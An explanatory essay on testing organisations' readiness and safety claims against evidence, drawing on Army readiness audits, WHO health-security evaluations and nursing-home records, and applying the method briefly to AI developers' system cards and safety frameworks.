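# Checking an organisation's safety claims against its observed performance

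## What a readiness claim says and what would test it

At the end of its 2023 deployment in Europe, a US armoured brigade reported that 96 of its 117 Bradley infantry fighting vehicles were fully mission capable. A joint inspection afterwards found all 117 unfit for use, according to a Pentagon Inspector General audit described by Stars and Stripes (2026).

Armies, health ministries, hospitals and other organisations that must be ready for danger regularly report on their own condition to people who act on the reports but cannot easily check them. In the Bradley case, the Army had to draw 97 replacement vehicles from its stores in Germany to equip the next unit. Developers, the companies that train advanced AI models, now publish similar reports about the safety of their products, and outside readers have to decide how much of each report to believe.

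Readiness is the ability to perform a stated task, under stated conditions, when the need arises. A self-report is an organisation's own statement or score about its readiness or safety, such as the brigade's count of 96. Observed performance is what the organisation or its system did in an exercise, in routine operation or in a real emergency. An external evaluation is a judgement by people outside the organisation, even if they read only the papers it gave them and observed no performance. An analyst therefore needs to know both who made a judgement and what they looked at. The Bradley inspectors looked at the vehicles, which are much better evidence than maintenance forms, but they judged the condition of the machines and did not watch crews fight in them.

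### Resources, procedures and performance

An organisation can have the equipment and a written procedure for a task and still be unable to do it. In *Ready or Not*, a book on how armed forces measure readiness, Hull (2026) draws roughly this distinction between two kinds of military reporting. In resource-based reporting, a unit counts its people, equipment and training. In capability-based reporting, the unit states whether it can perform the tasks its mission requires, answering "yes", "qualified yes" or "no".

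Hull describes an imaginary battalion that needs 800 people and has 755 available, or 94 per cent. The top personnel grade requires 90 per cent of total strength, so the battalion meets that requirement. But it can fill only 114 of its 141 leadership posts, or 81 per cent. Hull adds that, in theory, a battalion could be at full strength and consist entirely of privates. He concedes the familiar objection that fully staffed, equipped and trained units have lost battles many times, but thinks they are far more likely to win than units without people, equipment or training. A resource count is therefore weak evidence of readiness.

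The error can also run the other way. In 1991 Hull served in a reserve company that reached the Gulf short of officers, had almost no time to train together, and taped old radios into racks built for newer ones. By the usual measures it would have scored low, and by his account it accomplished its missions. (His account is itself a self-report.)

Public health officials draw a similar distinction. The International Health Regulations oblige states to maintain certain capacities for detecting and handling outbreaks. *Leveraging International Health Regulations (2005) to enhance health security* (Elhakim, Hamid and colleagues, 2025) describes the tools that the World Health Organization (WHO) offers for checking those capacities. Officials use some of the tools to establish whether a capacity exists, and use simulation exercises and reviews during or after real emergencies to find out whether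 it works. A written outbreak plan is evidence that a capacity exists. It shows that somebody thought about the task and assigned the duties, but not whether the people it names have read it or could carry it out in an emergency.

The US Army's training programme once prescribed hours for each task but set no standards of performance, according to a history on DVIDS, the US military's media service. A unit could complete the programme, and truthfully report that it had, without anyone learning how well it would fight. In November 1976 Major General Paul Gorman, who ran training policy at the Army's Training and Doctrine Command, told an audience at Fort Monmouth that the Army struggled to understand itself and had few data from ordinary units doing their jobs in "a well simulated operational environment". He proposed a huge simulated battlefield in the wilderness that would both train soldiers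 and supply the data. The Army built its combat training centres but still does not collect their results systematically, according to Jon Bate and Theo Lipsky, two Army officers who recount the speech for the Modern War Institute at West Point.

WHO instead added outside judges. States must score themselves every year, at present on 35 indicators. In February 2016 WHO published the first edition of its Joint External Evaluation, a voluntary exercise in which WHO staff and external experts work with national officials, review documents, visit sites and score each capacity from 1 (none) to 5 (sustainable). An analyst can then compare a participating country's own scores with the evaluators'. A checking system can have judges with less at stake without having the better evidence Gorman wanted, or the reverse. WHO's evaluators still rely a good deal on documents and on conversations with their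 hosts.

### The five parts of a claim

Official statements of readiness tend to combine several claims in one number or phrase. To test such a statement, an analyst has to break it down into a task, conditions, a standard, a time and a scope.

Three of these parts appear in the U.S. Army's *TMD publishes fourth TC in series* (2025), a notice of new guidance on how trainers evaluate soldiers. The task is the specific action someone must perform, the conditions are the circumstances in which they perform it, and the standard is the benchmark for success. Time covers both how soon the organisation could perform and how long the claim remains good. Scope covers which units, sites or products the claim includes. Hull reports that Pentagon discussions of readiness eventually come to three questions from the political scientist Richard Betts: ready for what, ready with what, and ready when? Hull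 finds that these questions can lead to circular discussion in meetings. They cause fewer problems in writing, where an analyst can put an answer beside each part of the claim and see which parts have none.

The US Army's C-ratings are an example. *Army Training* (1991), an audit by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates the US government for Congress, describes the ratings that active units sent up the chain of command each month. For the training rating, the commander estimated how many more days the unit needed to become fully trained in all its essential wartime tasks, and that estimate determined the grade. A 1963 Army regulation had attached much stricter times to the same labels, though for a somewhat different quantity: how soon a unit could reach C-1 once it filled its shortages of people and equipment.

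| Rating | Days to reach C-1 under the 1963 regulation (Hull) | Days to become fully trained, 1991 (GAO) |
|---|---|---|
| C-1 | 0 | 0–14 |
| C-2 | 5 | 15–28 |
| C-3 | 20 | 29–42 |
| C-4 | 60 | more than 42 |
| C-5 | more than 60 | not listed |

In 1991, a training grade of C-1 meant that a unit needed no more than 14 days of training to be fully trained in everything on its list of essential wartime tasks. A reader who took it to mean "ready today" could be wrong by two weeks, even if the commander had estimated perfectly. According to Army doctrine, the grade referred to performance in likely combat conditions, although commanders mostly based their estimates on training at their home bases. The grade covered only one unit's training, because commanders graded people and equipment separately.

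A C-rating is also a forecast, and the commander who makes it is grading their own work. Senior officers used the grades to choose forces for real operations, so they needed accurate forecasts from people with a reason to be optimistic. Others can check a forecast against what happens, and all seven battalions that GAO compared did worse at a training centre than their reports had indicated. The Army has since dropped the fixed day counts because, Hull explains, the time a unit needs depends heavily on matters beyond its control, or even its understanding. That is a fair reason, but the grade alone no longer commits a commander to a date, which was the easiest part of the forecast to check.

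### Three kinds of AI safety claim

AI developers make safety claims mainly in two kinds of document. A system card accompanies a model and reports its tests, risks and safeguards. A safety framework sets out the developer's rules for which dangerous capabilities trigger which precautions. The claims are about what a model can do, how well a safeguard works, or what the company does.

Claims about what a model can do are often negative, for instance that it cannot yet give serious help to someone building a weapon. This changes what counts as a hard test. A stronger opponent makes for a harder test of a battalion's claim that it can attack at night, but the test of a claim that a model lacks an ability is harder when the testers are better at drawing that ability out, with good tools, plenty of time and repeated attempts. If the testers make only a half-hearted attempt, the model's failure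 is very little evidence that it lacks the ability.

Claims about safeguards are closest to the military case, because a safeguard has to work against an opponent. Suppose a developer wrote in a system card, "Our filter blocks 99 per cent of attempts to obtain help with biological weapons." An assessor (an outside person or body that checks a claim) could split this claim as follows.

- **Task.** The filter has to stop harmful help from reaching the user. "Blocks" might mean that the model refuses, that the filter cuts off an answer halfway, or that staff see an alert the next day.
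- **Conditions.** The attempts might be blunt questions from a list that employees wrote, or the work of skilled attackers who know how the filter operates.
- **Standard.** The figure of 99 per cent refers to attempts, and an attacker can make many. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.
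- **Time.** The developer tested a certain version of the filter on a certain date, and may have changed the filter or the model since.
- **Scope.** The filter might cover the public chat application and leave out the interface that business customers use, or work well in English and poorly in other languages.

Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who finds a working trick can use it again, and one who lacks the skill may fail every time, so the 63 per cent figure illustrates the problem but is not an estimate of risk. A testable version of the claim, also invented, might read: "In March, ten outside specialists, each with forty hours and a description of the filter, obtained no usable instructions from the current model through any product we sell." This sounds less impressive than 99 per cent, but it gives an assessor far more to check.

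Some claims about what the company does describe present practice, such as whether staff test every model before release and who may overrule them. An assessor with access to records could check these now. Other claims are promises about events that have not happened, such as what the company will do if a model crosses a dangerous threshold. A promise to stop a release is a procedure, like an emergency plan, and is not really tested until keeping it would cost the company money.

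### Why a report and a performance differ

A gap between an organisation's safety claims and its observed performance can have four broad causes, which call for different responses from the analyst. Dishonesty is one of them, and often the first that comes to mind.

A motive to mislead can lead to softened reports as well as outright lies. Officers at several units told GAO that evaluators often softened their comments to avoid damaging a commander's career. They said significant weaknesses came up in conversation but were left out of the formal report. GAO did not measure how often this happened, so the evidence is the opinion of people who had seen the system at work. It is still useful because these evaluators came from outside the unit, which suggests that using an outsider removes only part of the motive if that person belongs to the same profession and chain of command.

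A commander may also be honest but not know whether the unit is ready. None of the home training that GAO observed simulated the loss of key leaders, so participants could not have learned whether the unit would hold together without them. Higher commands had formally evaluated four of the battalions at home before they went to a training centre, but three of those evaluations left out most of the essential tasks for nuclear, biological and chemical warfare. A commander who rated such a unit as ready for a gas attack was guessing. Developers can be in the same position when an attacker thinks of something that their own testers did not try. The remedy in these cases is a harder test rather than more candour.

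Two truthful people can disagree widely about readiness if they define it differently. The commander of the Bradley brigade told the Inspector General that most of his vehicles had been able "to run, shoot, and communicate", and that the brigade therefore considered them mission capable. The inspectors applied a stricter standard and found 36 faults on one vehicle that the brigade had listed as fully capable. The Inspector General concluded that the brigade had reported improperly and given a false picture of readiness. That criticism is reasonable, because the next unit needed to know how much repair the vehicles required. But the commander's remark may well have been true of the task he had in mind.

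Vague standards have a similar effect. In 1991, Army commanders graded each task as "trained", "needs practice" or "untrained", depending on whether shortcomings were "significant" or "severe". The regulations let commanders decide what those words meant. GAO found that one artillery commander had graded fire support as "trained" despite grading four of its seven subtasks as "needs practice".

Differences of definition also complicate the statistics. Bate and Lipsky matched the monthly readiness reports of cavalry units with their results in 56 simulated battles at the National Training Center in California. The correlation between reported training proficiency and the observers' scores was −0.009, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no linear relation. Taken at face value, the reports were no guide to performance. Bate and Lipsky call the finding tentative, with good reason. The battles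 were few and not independent, and the centre's staff often adjust the strength of the opposing force to suit the visiting unit, which would make good and bad units look more alike than they are. The two measures may also have been designed for different purposes. The result is a reason to distrust the reports and collect better data, but it is too weak to show how much to discount them.

Finally, a report can be true when someone writes it and false a few months later, so the first thing to check is its date. The Army held back routine transfers until units had finished at a training centre, and then many key people left at once. One field artillery battalion lost nearly 60 per cent of the soldiers in its key leadership positions. Four of the seven battalions that GAO contacted after their return did little or no unit training for at least three months, yet only two of the seven lowered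 their training grade below what they had reported before the visit. A brigade training officer told GAO that last month's grade carried over unless training results showed a serious decline, and a unit that hardly trained had few results that could show one. Similarly, AI developers can alter a model, a filter or the team that runs it after the tests in the system card.

### What each kind of evidence can show

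Evidence about readiness ranges from documents, which cost little to produce, to real emergencies, which nobody would cause just to test readiness. Inspections, operating records and exercises fall in between. WHO recognises four types of exercise. In tabletop exercises, people talk through a scenario, while in drills, functional exercises and full-scale exercises, they carry out some or all of the response. The table orders the evidence from the weakest evidence of performance to the strongest.

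| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Plans, policies and inventories | Someone wrote the procedure or bought the equipment | Whether anyone can use it |
| Inspection | The equipment exists and works on the day | Whether people can perform with it under pressure |
| Tabletop exercise | People know their roles and can spot gaps in a plan | Whether the actions they describe would succeed |
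| Drill or functional exercise | One procedure or function works in practice | Whether all the parts work together |
| Full-scale exercise | The organisation can do the whole task in a simulation | How closely the simulation resembles the real thing |
| Records of routine operation | How often the organisation succeeds under ordinary demand | How it copes with rare or extreme demand |
| Real emergency | What the organisation did when it counted | Whether the next emergency would go the same way |

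This order of evidence is a rule of thumb, since the strength of evidence depends on the claim being tested. Years of uneventful routine operation strongly support a claim about ordinary days but barely support one about catastrophe, for which a severe exercise is better evidence. Hull's company did well enough in the desert in 1991, but that does not show how it would have done in the European war for which much of the force had trained.

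The source of the account matters too. After an outbreak, health officials, responders and community representatives often meet in a workshop to discuss what went well and what did not, a method that Elhakim and colleagues describe in countries of the Eastern Mediterranean. The record of a real emergency then comes largely from the people who managed it, so some of the highest-ranking evidence in the table is self-reported.

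Strong evidence is also scarce and goes out of date. When GAO recommended that the Army base its training grades on results from the combat training centres, the Department of Defense objected that a unit visited a centre only about once in a commander's two-year tour. GAO answered that commanders should use the centre's result as a baseline and adjust it each month for later training and the loss of key people. Most claims can be assessed the same way, by starting from the result of the most demanding test on record, however old, and adjusting it as weaker, newer evidence comes in.

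An AI developer's system card and safety framework count as documents, even where they report experiments. The developer's own tests are like exercises that a unit designs and marks for itself. An attack on a safeguard by skilled outsiders is closer to a full-scale exercise with a real opponent, provided the outsiders have enough time and access to act as an attacker would. Incidents after release correspond to real emergencies. Only a real case is a good test of a developer's promise to hold back a dangerous model, because a rehearsal of the decision leaves out the competitors and the lost revenue.

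## Judging evidence from exercises and inspections

In GAO's 1991 audit, seven battalions fell short of their readiness reports at combat training centres, where each fought a resident opposing force for 11 to 14 days. GAO's investigators also watched units train at their home bases. The centres' observers recorded what went wrong in some detail, so a reader can compare a commander's grade for a task with what happened when the battalion attempted it.

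### Seven battalions, task by task

Each quarter, commanders told higher headquarters how well their battalions could perform each essential wartime task. GAO compared these assessments with the centres' evaluations of the same tasks. The comparison took some work because the centres sorted their findings by mission and by function, such as fire support, rather than by the tasks on the commander's list.

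Five of the seven battalions had reported a training grade of C-1, which meant that they needed at most 14 more days of training. At the end of a 14-day exercise, they still had not mastered many of their essential tasks. This comes close to a direct test of the forecast, because the exercise lasted as long as the training they were supposed to need. The test is a little unfair to the commanders, since a battalion under attack has less time to correct its faults than one that sets its own training programme.

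One of the five was a mechanised infantry battalion, which fought at the National Training Center in California. The table gives some of its commander's grades and the observers' comments.

| Task | Commander's grade | What the observers recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Command and control | Trained | On day 6, the operations centre could not track its own units or the enemy. On day 10, two enemy vehicles destroyed it once it stopped moving. |
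| Fight a meeting engagement (an unplanned clash on the move) | Trained | The companies fought separately and failed to destroy the enemy's forward detachment. |
| Pass through another unit's lines | Needs practice | On day 11, the battalion scouted its routes poorly and never got into formation. The enemy destroyed two thirds of the force. |
| Employ fire support | Trained | Mortar crews fired 105 rounds to no effect on day 7. In a live-fire mission, six rounds landed 1,800 metres short. |
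| Run supply operations | Trained | The battalion had great difficulty resupplying its forward units. |
| React to a chemical attack | Trained | On day 3, 114 of the 125 soldiers whom the observers watched did not react properly. |

The strongest evidence against the commander's grades comes from failures that can't be blamed on an unusually hard test. The enemy did not cause the mortar rounds to fall short, and soldiers who don't know how to react to a chemical attack will fail against any opponent that uses chemical weapons. The attack on the operations centre on day 10 is weaker evidence, because a weaker enemy might have spared it.

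GAO found similar differences in a field artillery battalion. Its commander had graded fire support as "trained", but the battalion could not provide effective fire support during the entire exercise. Its staff's situation map did not show the positions of friendly units. On one day, the battalion ordered guns to move too late and lost three platoons to enemy fire. In a later attack, it laid mines by artillery at the wrong time and in the wrong place.

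A light infantry battalion had a grade of "trained" for air assault, in which helicopters carry troops into an attack. At the centre, its assault force landed in the wrong location and suffered casualties from friendly fire. The commander had graded the battalion "needs practice" in the other five areas for which GAO printed grades, including defence and chemical warfare. The observers' comments supported those lower grades, noting that some platoons were lost for more than 12 hours at night. Yet the battalion's overall training grade was C-1. A superior who saw only that grade would have missed the warnings the commander had recorded.

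GAO picked the battalions by judgement, not at random, and its description of its method lists six active battalions, although its findings cover seven. Its tables give examples where the grades and the results disagreed, so they don't show how often the two agreed. The centres also wrote comments instead of using the commanders' scale. Nobody can therefore calculate from this study how far the average commander overrated a battalion. The direction of the error is much better established, because officials throughout the Army told GAO they knew that units generally performed better at home than at the centres.

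### Why the centres gave lower results

At the National Training Center, visiting units faced an opposing force of 2,800 people who used Soviet tactics and drove American vehicles made to look like Soviet ones. Its counterpart for light infantry, the Joint Readiness Training Center in Arkansas, had an opposing force of about 300. Opponents at units' home bases varied much more. One base had a well-trained cavalry unit as its opposing force, but at another an infantry battalion practised against a platoon of engineers. GAO observed no home exercise in which units had to defend against simulated artillery attacks.

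Conditions at home were easier too. One infantry unit marked a chemically contaminated area by putting warning cards on the ground and trees, but held the exercise at night, when the soldiers could not see the cards. Some exercises stopped at the weekend, and the soldiers went back to barracks while their equipment stayed in the field. Commanders had practical reasons for some of these choices. They told GAO that practising resupply would take up valuable training time, and officials at most units said chemical suits were so hot they interfered with training. These choices may be sensible for teaching soldiers, but they make a home exercise a poor test of whether a battalion could fight.

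The scoring also differed. At home, a unit's own leaders ran most of the reviews after an exercise. The centres had a large staff of independent observers, who recorded radio traffic and filmed the battles. (Laser equipment that registers hits does not explain the difference, because the battalions used it at home as well.)

A battalion that went to a centre therefore met a stronger opponent, harder conditions and stricter observers, and GAO could not separate their effects. Some officials at the Army's Training and Doctrine Command thought the centres were too demanding. They believed the opposing force was more formidable than any enemy the units were likely to meet, and the stress was worse than in real war. If they were right, a battalion could lose at a centre and still be ready for war. Other officials thought the centres came closer to what Army doctrine required.

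The equipment may also have put visitors at a disadvantage. GAO's *Military Readiness* (1999), a later study of the same centres, found that units at the National Training Center drew their tanks and fighting vehicles from a worn-out local stock. On an average day, 15 per cent of the crews missed training because their vehicles had broken down. Most crews also used newer models at home. A unit's poor result in these circumstances partly reflects the centre's vehicles.

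By then, the centres were also making the battles easier because units were arriving less well prepared. The centres capped the opposing force's use of artillery, mines and chemical weapons, and limited how many vehicles its scouts could destroy with artillery at night. An Army official told GAO that, as a result, many commanders left overrating their units. A respectable score at a centre in 1998 was therefore weaker evidence of readiness than the same score against an unrestricted enemy.

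### Outside evaluators and inspectors

Outside evaluators sometimes give an organisation higher marks than it gives itself. In 1991, GAO examined how active Army evaluators judged National Guard units during their annual two weeks of training. One evaluator graded an engineer company above "untrained" for chemical warfare, although soldiers did not know how to put on their masks or suits and the company's own commander had just graded it as untrained.

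The evaluators had little time. They spent about half of each day watching, and most finished their reports by the end of the first week. One company commander said his evaluator, who had a company of his own to run, appeared once in two weeks. Another evaluator wrote that a support battalion did well in tactical conditions, but also noted that some of its soldiers wore fluorescent sunglasses and put white tape around their tents. Higher headquarters generally looked at the grades and rarely read the comments. An analyst with access to both should start with the comments, because the contradictions were there.

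The Gulf War soon tested the Guard's reports. Three Guard combat brigades had estimated that they would need 28 to 42 days of training after mobilisation before they could deploy. In 1995, GAO reported that the two brigades that completed the training had taken 91 and 106 days, and none of the three went to the Gulf. Army officials believed that the peacetime evaluations behind the brigades' plans had overstated their proficiency, as GAO had found in September 1991. Active Army trainers designed the longer programmes and may have set a higher standard than the Guard had assumed. Even so, the training took more than twice as long as the highest estimate, so the estimates were of little use for planning a war.

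An inspection of equipment is less open to interpretation, but its result still depends on how the rules define readiness. GAO pointed out that under the Army's rules in 1999, a tank could count as fully mission capable even if the driver's night sight and the commander's thermal viewer did not work. An inspector could apply the rule correctly and pass a tank whose crew would struggle to see in the dark.

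An inspection result also describes a unit's condition only on the day of the inspection. A typical unit at the National Training Center began with 85 to 90 per cent of its vehicles in the fully capable category. The vehicles then covered more than 300 miles of rough desert while spare parts ran short, and by the centre commander's account, the share that still worked fell to between 65 and 75 per cent. Both sets of figures could be accurate, but someone planning for two weeks of fighting would need the later one. An inspection can therefore rule out readiness more easily than it can establish it, because vehicles that work on the first day may still break down during the fighting.

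### How an exercise result ages

The Department of Defense told GAO that units visited the centres too rarely to keep training grades current. Officials added that many support units never went, and that readiness depended on much more than a short period of training. But they accepted that a centre's result should weigh heavily in a commander's assessment.

GAO proposed treating a unit's result at a centre as a baseline and updating it monthly. A battalion that failed at chemical defence would keep a poor grade for that task until it had taken steps to fix the problem. Units that never visited a centre would need another method.

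GAO also objected to describing a visit as a short period of training, because units spent months preparing for it. Units about to go got priority for land and supplies, and other units used what was left. One battalion commander said his unit had done no manoeuvre training at platoon level or above for eight months because of other duties at its base. Officials told GAO that units reached their highest readiness at the end of a visit. The result is therefore close to a battalion's best, and an analyst who uses it to estimate later readiness should expect decline unless there is evidence to the contrary.

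The battalions were likely to decline quickly because unit training lapsed for months and key leaders left. One battalion replaced three company commanders and six platoon leaders. A brigade operations officer explained that new leaders need time to learn what their subordinates can do, and the subordinates have to learn how the new leaders work.

The readiness reports showed little of this. Two battalions lowered their training grades, but only the mechanised infantry battalion did so because of turnover; the other, an armoured battalion, was changing to a new type of tank. The artillery battalion, which had lost most of its key leaders, stayed at C-1, as did two light infantry battalions. GAO's figures for a second armoured battalion end in the month GAO visited, so they cannot show a later fall. The rules did not require commanders to count their officers' experience, so a commander could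 follow the rules exactly and still report a C-1 that no longer described the unit.

Eight years later, GAO took a larger sample, sending questionnaires to the commanders of all 123 active battalions that had trained at a centre in fiscal year 1998. Of these, 96 replied. Within 90 days of the exercise, 57 per cent of the battalions had lost their operations officer, 55 per cent their executive officer and 21 per cent their commander. In all, 95 per cent reported a significant loss of key people, and 76 per cent of the commanders said that they had been unable to work on all the weaknesses the exercise had exposed. Yet GAO found that 54 of the 96 battalions had officially reported the same or higher readiness over those 90 days.

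One commander at Fort Hood said that turnover had left his battalion mostly untrained within 30 days. The battalion had also borrowed 16 tank crews for the exercise and returned them afterwards, so part of the force that the centre assessed was not its own. Anyone asking what has changed since an exercise should therefore also ask who took part.

The Army has since tried to make training grades less dependent on opinion. Army Times's *Objective T* described a scheme that would combine a unit's proficiency in its essential tasks, its performance in live firing and its soldiers' weapons qualifications. The U.S. Army's *Objective T*, an article on one battalion's training plan, recommended combat-like conditions and an external evaluator for the highest level of readiness. Observers record how a unit performs a task, but the commander still makes the final judgement. The U.S. Army's *Training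 fact sheet* (2024), quoting the field manual, states that "only commanders assess unit training". For an outside analyst, the observers' record is usually the better document to request.

### Readiness reports and 56 battles

GAO relied on written comments, whereas Bate and Lipsky's comparison for the Modern War Institute used numbers. They went through more than 500 documents from the National Training Center to assemble their set of 56 battles. They studied only cavalry squadrons because the observers assigned to the cavalry had decided on their own to record the same measures every time. The readiness reports came from the six months before each battle.

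| What the unit had reported | What the centre's records showed | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Proficiency in essential tasks | Observers' scores for performance in battle | −0.009 |
| Share of personnel able to deploy | Share of assigned personnel that the unit brought | −0.488 |
| Readiness of equipment overall | Readiness of equipment during battles | Weak, positive |
| Readiness of the most important equipment | Readiness of that equipment during battles | No positive relation |

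The sample is so small that even the near-zero result for training is uncertain. If the battles had been independent, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about −0.27 to 0.25, which would rule out a strong relation between reports and performance but not a modest one. But a squadron can fight several battles in one visit, with the same reports applying to each, so the battles were not independent and the true uncertainty is greater.

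Another difficulty is that the staff habitually adjust the opposing force. If a good squadron faces a hard enemy and a poor one faces an easy enemy, both may receive middling scores. Their readiness reports could then be perfectly accurate and still show no correlation with the scores. Bate and Lipsky name this adjustment as the most important factor missing from their data, and GAO's account of the limits on artillery and mines in 1998 gives an idea of how large it could be.

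The personnel result compares two head counts, so it is harder to attribute to the enemy. Units that reported more of their people as deployable tended to bring a smaller share of them. This may have an innocent explanation, since a squadron with few fit soldiers might have needed to bring nearly all of them, while a healthier one could leave some at home for other duties. Bate and Lipsky say only that the dataset is too small for a firm conclusion and that the result deserves further study.

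In the regressions, which estimate the effects of several factors together, squadrons with more experienced commanders and command sergeants major (the senior enlisted soldiers) performed better, as did squadrons that had reported healthier equipment overall. So the equipment part of the readiness report did seem to have some predictive value, although the commander's judgement of training had none that was detectable. With so few battles and several possible factors, some of these relations may be due to chance.

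Older Army research makes the result for leaders more credible. *The Relationship of Unit Training and Personnel Factors to Combat Performance*, a preliminary analysis of units at the same centre, found that units did better when their leaders had been in their posts longer. Time in a post is not the same as experience, but an analyst can look up both. *Relationships Among CCF Performance, Optempo, and Mission Performance* describes earlier findings that the mileage of a unit's combat vehicles helped predict how a brigade would do. If these results hold, an analyst may learn more from service records and vehicle mileage than from a commander's opinion of the unit.

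This dataset is surprisingly small to be among the better evidence on the subject, given that the Army has run hundreds of expensive exercises. Two officers had to assemble the results of 56 battles by hand. The data Gorman had hoped for were already a disappointment in 1986, when GAO found that the Army could not use them for overall assessments and that units in 1985 were showing many of the same problems as in 1981.

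### Questions to put to an exercise

Before relying on an exercise, an analyst should find out who chose the task, how much notice the participants had, whether the opponent could win, who scored the result, what the exercise left out and what has changed since. The mechanised infantry battalion's visit to the National Training Center is a useful case because GAO's report contains most of this information.

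This battalion's formal evaluation at home was one of the three that had largely skipped chemical warfare, yet its commander graded its reaction to a chemical attack as "trained". The centre required visiting units to attack and defend, and it subjected the battalion to simulated chemical attacks. More than 90 per cent of the soldiers observed there reacted incorrectly. An organisation that sets its own test can leave out the area where it performs worst without intending to deceive anyone, and so can an AI developer that chooses which tests to run on its own model.

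The battalion also had plenty of notice. Heavy units went to the centre about every 14 to 16 months and trained specially for it. The battalion's failure is more telling because it came despite this preparation. A success would have left open whether the battalion could do as well without months of preparation.

Success against an opponent that has no chance of winning is almost worthless as evidence. In this exercise the opponent could win, and on day 11 it destroyed two thirds of the force being tested. Readers who agree that the opposing force was stronger than a real enemy should give the lost battles less weight, but its strength does not excuse the errors in chemical defence.

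Independent observers scored the exercise, with recordings to support them. Their most useful findings are counts, such as 114 soldiers out of 125, because a phrase like "great difficulty" leaves more to the observer's judgement. But the count covers only the soldiers the observers watched, and GAO does not explain how they came to watch those 125.

The exercise also left out fighting in towns. The National Training Center still offered no urban combat in 1999, and its commander expected future enemies to retreat into cities because they had seen that they could not beat American forces in the open. The battalion's result in the desert, whether a win or a loss, therefore does not show how it would have fought in a town.

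The battalion still reported C-1 in the month after its visit, then dropped to C-2 a month later because of turnover. The lower grade went some way towards reflecting the loss of leaders, but it did not show whether anyone had since taught the soldiers to protect themselves against chemicals. To find that out, an analyst would need a record of later training or, preferably, another test. The enemy can also change after a test. *How the Army's training 'crucible' bases are changing* (White, 2026) reports that thousands of drones now fill the skies over training in Germany. A battalion that did well there before the drones came may be unready for what it would face today, even if it has kept all its leaders.

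## Judging evidence from operational records and real emergencies

An exercise tests an organisation for a few days on a chosen task. Records of routine work cover far more time, and real emergencies involve real danger, but nobody designs either as a test. An organisation with few recorded accidents may be careful, but it may also rarely face danger, fail to notice its accidents, or have been lucky. An analyst has to address these other explanations before concluding that the organisation is careful.

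### Four checks on a record

The analyst should first check who made the record. A record that an organisation keeps about itself is another self-report, like the safety claim being checked. A better source is a record that someone else made for a different purpose, such as a hospital's bill for treating a nursing home resident's injury. Hospitals seldom have a reason to protect a nursing home's reputation, though they have other reasons to distort a bill.

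The next two checks are exposure, meaning how much danger the organisation faced, and detection, meaning what share of its failures anyone noticed and wrote down. An analyst who can estimate both can correct the count:

failures per unit of exposure = recorded failures ÷ (share detected × exposure)

Suppose that two invented organisations, A and B, face the same amount of danger in a year.

| | A | B |
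|---|---|---|
| Recorded failures | 10 | 4 |
| Share of failures detected | 80% | 20% |
| Corrected number of failures | 12.5 | 20 |

B performed worse than A, although its record looks better. This result depends heavily on B's detection rate, because B would have had fewer failures than A if it had detected more than 32 per cent of them (4 ÷ 0.32 = 12.5). The result depends just as much on exposure. If B had faced twice as much danger as A, its 20 failures would be equivalent to 10 at A's level of exposure, which is fewer than A's 12.5.

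An analyst needs a second list of failures to estimate the share that an organisation detects. If hospital bills show 50 serious falls among a nursing home's residents, and the home recorded 30 of them, its detection rate is about 60 per cent. This assumes that the falls on the hospital's list are typical. If both lists tend to miss the same falls, such as those that nobody saw, the estimate will be too high.

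Finally, the difference between A and B could be due to chance. Even if both had the same underlying rate of recorded failures, 14 failures would split at least as unevenly as 10 to 4, in either direction, about 18 per cent of the time. After correction for detection, the 95 per cent interval is about 6 to 23 failures for A and about 5 to 51 for B. These calculations treat the failures as independent and the detection rates as exactly known, so the real uncertainty is greater. B is probably worse, but these records are far from sufficient to prove it.

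A record with no failures can mislead in the same way. If an organisation completes *n* independent occasions without a failure, the chance of failure on each one could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 per cent confidence limit. Three hundred days without a failure are therefore compatible with a 1 per cent chance of failure each day.

### Falls in nursing homes and deaths in hospitals

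American nursing homes record residents' falls in regular assessments, which the federal government used to rate homes on a public website, Nursing Home Compare. Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry (2020), in *Assessment of nursing home reporting of major injury falls*, checked the assessments against hospitals' claims for payment from Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people. The claims for 2011 to 2015 showed about 150,000 falls with serious injuries among residents, of which the homes had reported 57.5 per cent.

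The website understated the danger, and because homes left out different shares of their falls, it may also have ranked them wrongly. Homes reported about 59 per cent of the falls of white residents and 46 per cent of those of other residents, and the fall rates they reported correlated only weakly with the rates in the claims. A family that chose a home for its low number of reported falls might have chosen one that kept poor records.

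The claims don't show why the homes left falls out. Some staff may have concealed them, while others may not have updated a form after the resident went to hospital. The claims also omit falls that didn't lead to a hospital visit. Even so, this is unusually good evidence, because the self-report and the independent record cover the same events.

A comparison between a self-report and a result is harder to interpret when the result has many causes. The Leapfrog Group, an American coalition of employers, asks hospitals to score themselves on how far they have adopted recommended safety practices. In *Association between hospital-reported Leapfrog Safe Practices Scores and inpatient mortality*, Kernisan and others (2009) compared the scores of 155 hospitals with their patients' deaths. They divided the hospitals into four groups by score and, after adjusting for differences between patients,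 found a death rate of about 2 per cent in every group.

The hospitals may have exaggerated, or they may have adopted the practices as they claimed, with little effect on deaths, since most people who die in hospital die of the illness that brought them there. The study is good evidence that patients could not use the scores to find a hospital with fewer deaths, but weak evidence that the hospitals' answers were false. Testing the answers would have required observing whether staff followed the practices.

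### Preparedness scores and deaths from COVID-19

Countries present the same difficulty on a larger scale. In October 2019, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index, developed with the Economist Intelligence Unit. It uses public sources to score 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States came first and Britain second. COVID-19 emerged within months, giving researchers a rare chance to test both the index and WHO's Joint External Evaluation.

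Both of these are outside assessments, so a mismatch between the scores and events would be evidence against the assessors' methods, not evidence that governments had exaggerated.

Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, compared countries' scores on both measures with their deaths per million people in the first months of the pandemic. Countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths, though the correlations were weak (0.31 for the index and 0.37 for the Joint External Evaluation). When the researchers allowed for other differences between countries, neither score significantly predicted deaths up to 1 July 2020. Each additional percentage point of the population aged 65 or over was associated with a death rate about 10 per cent higher.

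Exposure also affected how quickly countries found their first COVID-19 case. Haider and colleagues studied how long this took in the 26 countries outside China that had reported cases by 20 February 2020. Once they excluded Nepal as an outlier, the risk of importing the virus by air from China explained most of the variation, and preparedness scores added very little. A late first detection may therefore reflect either poor laboratories or few visitors from Wuhan.

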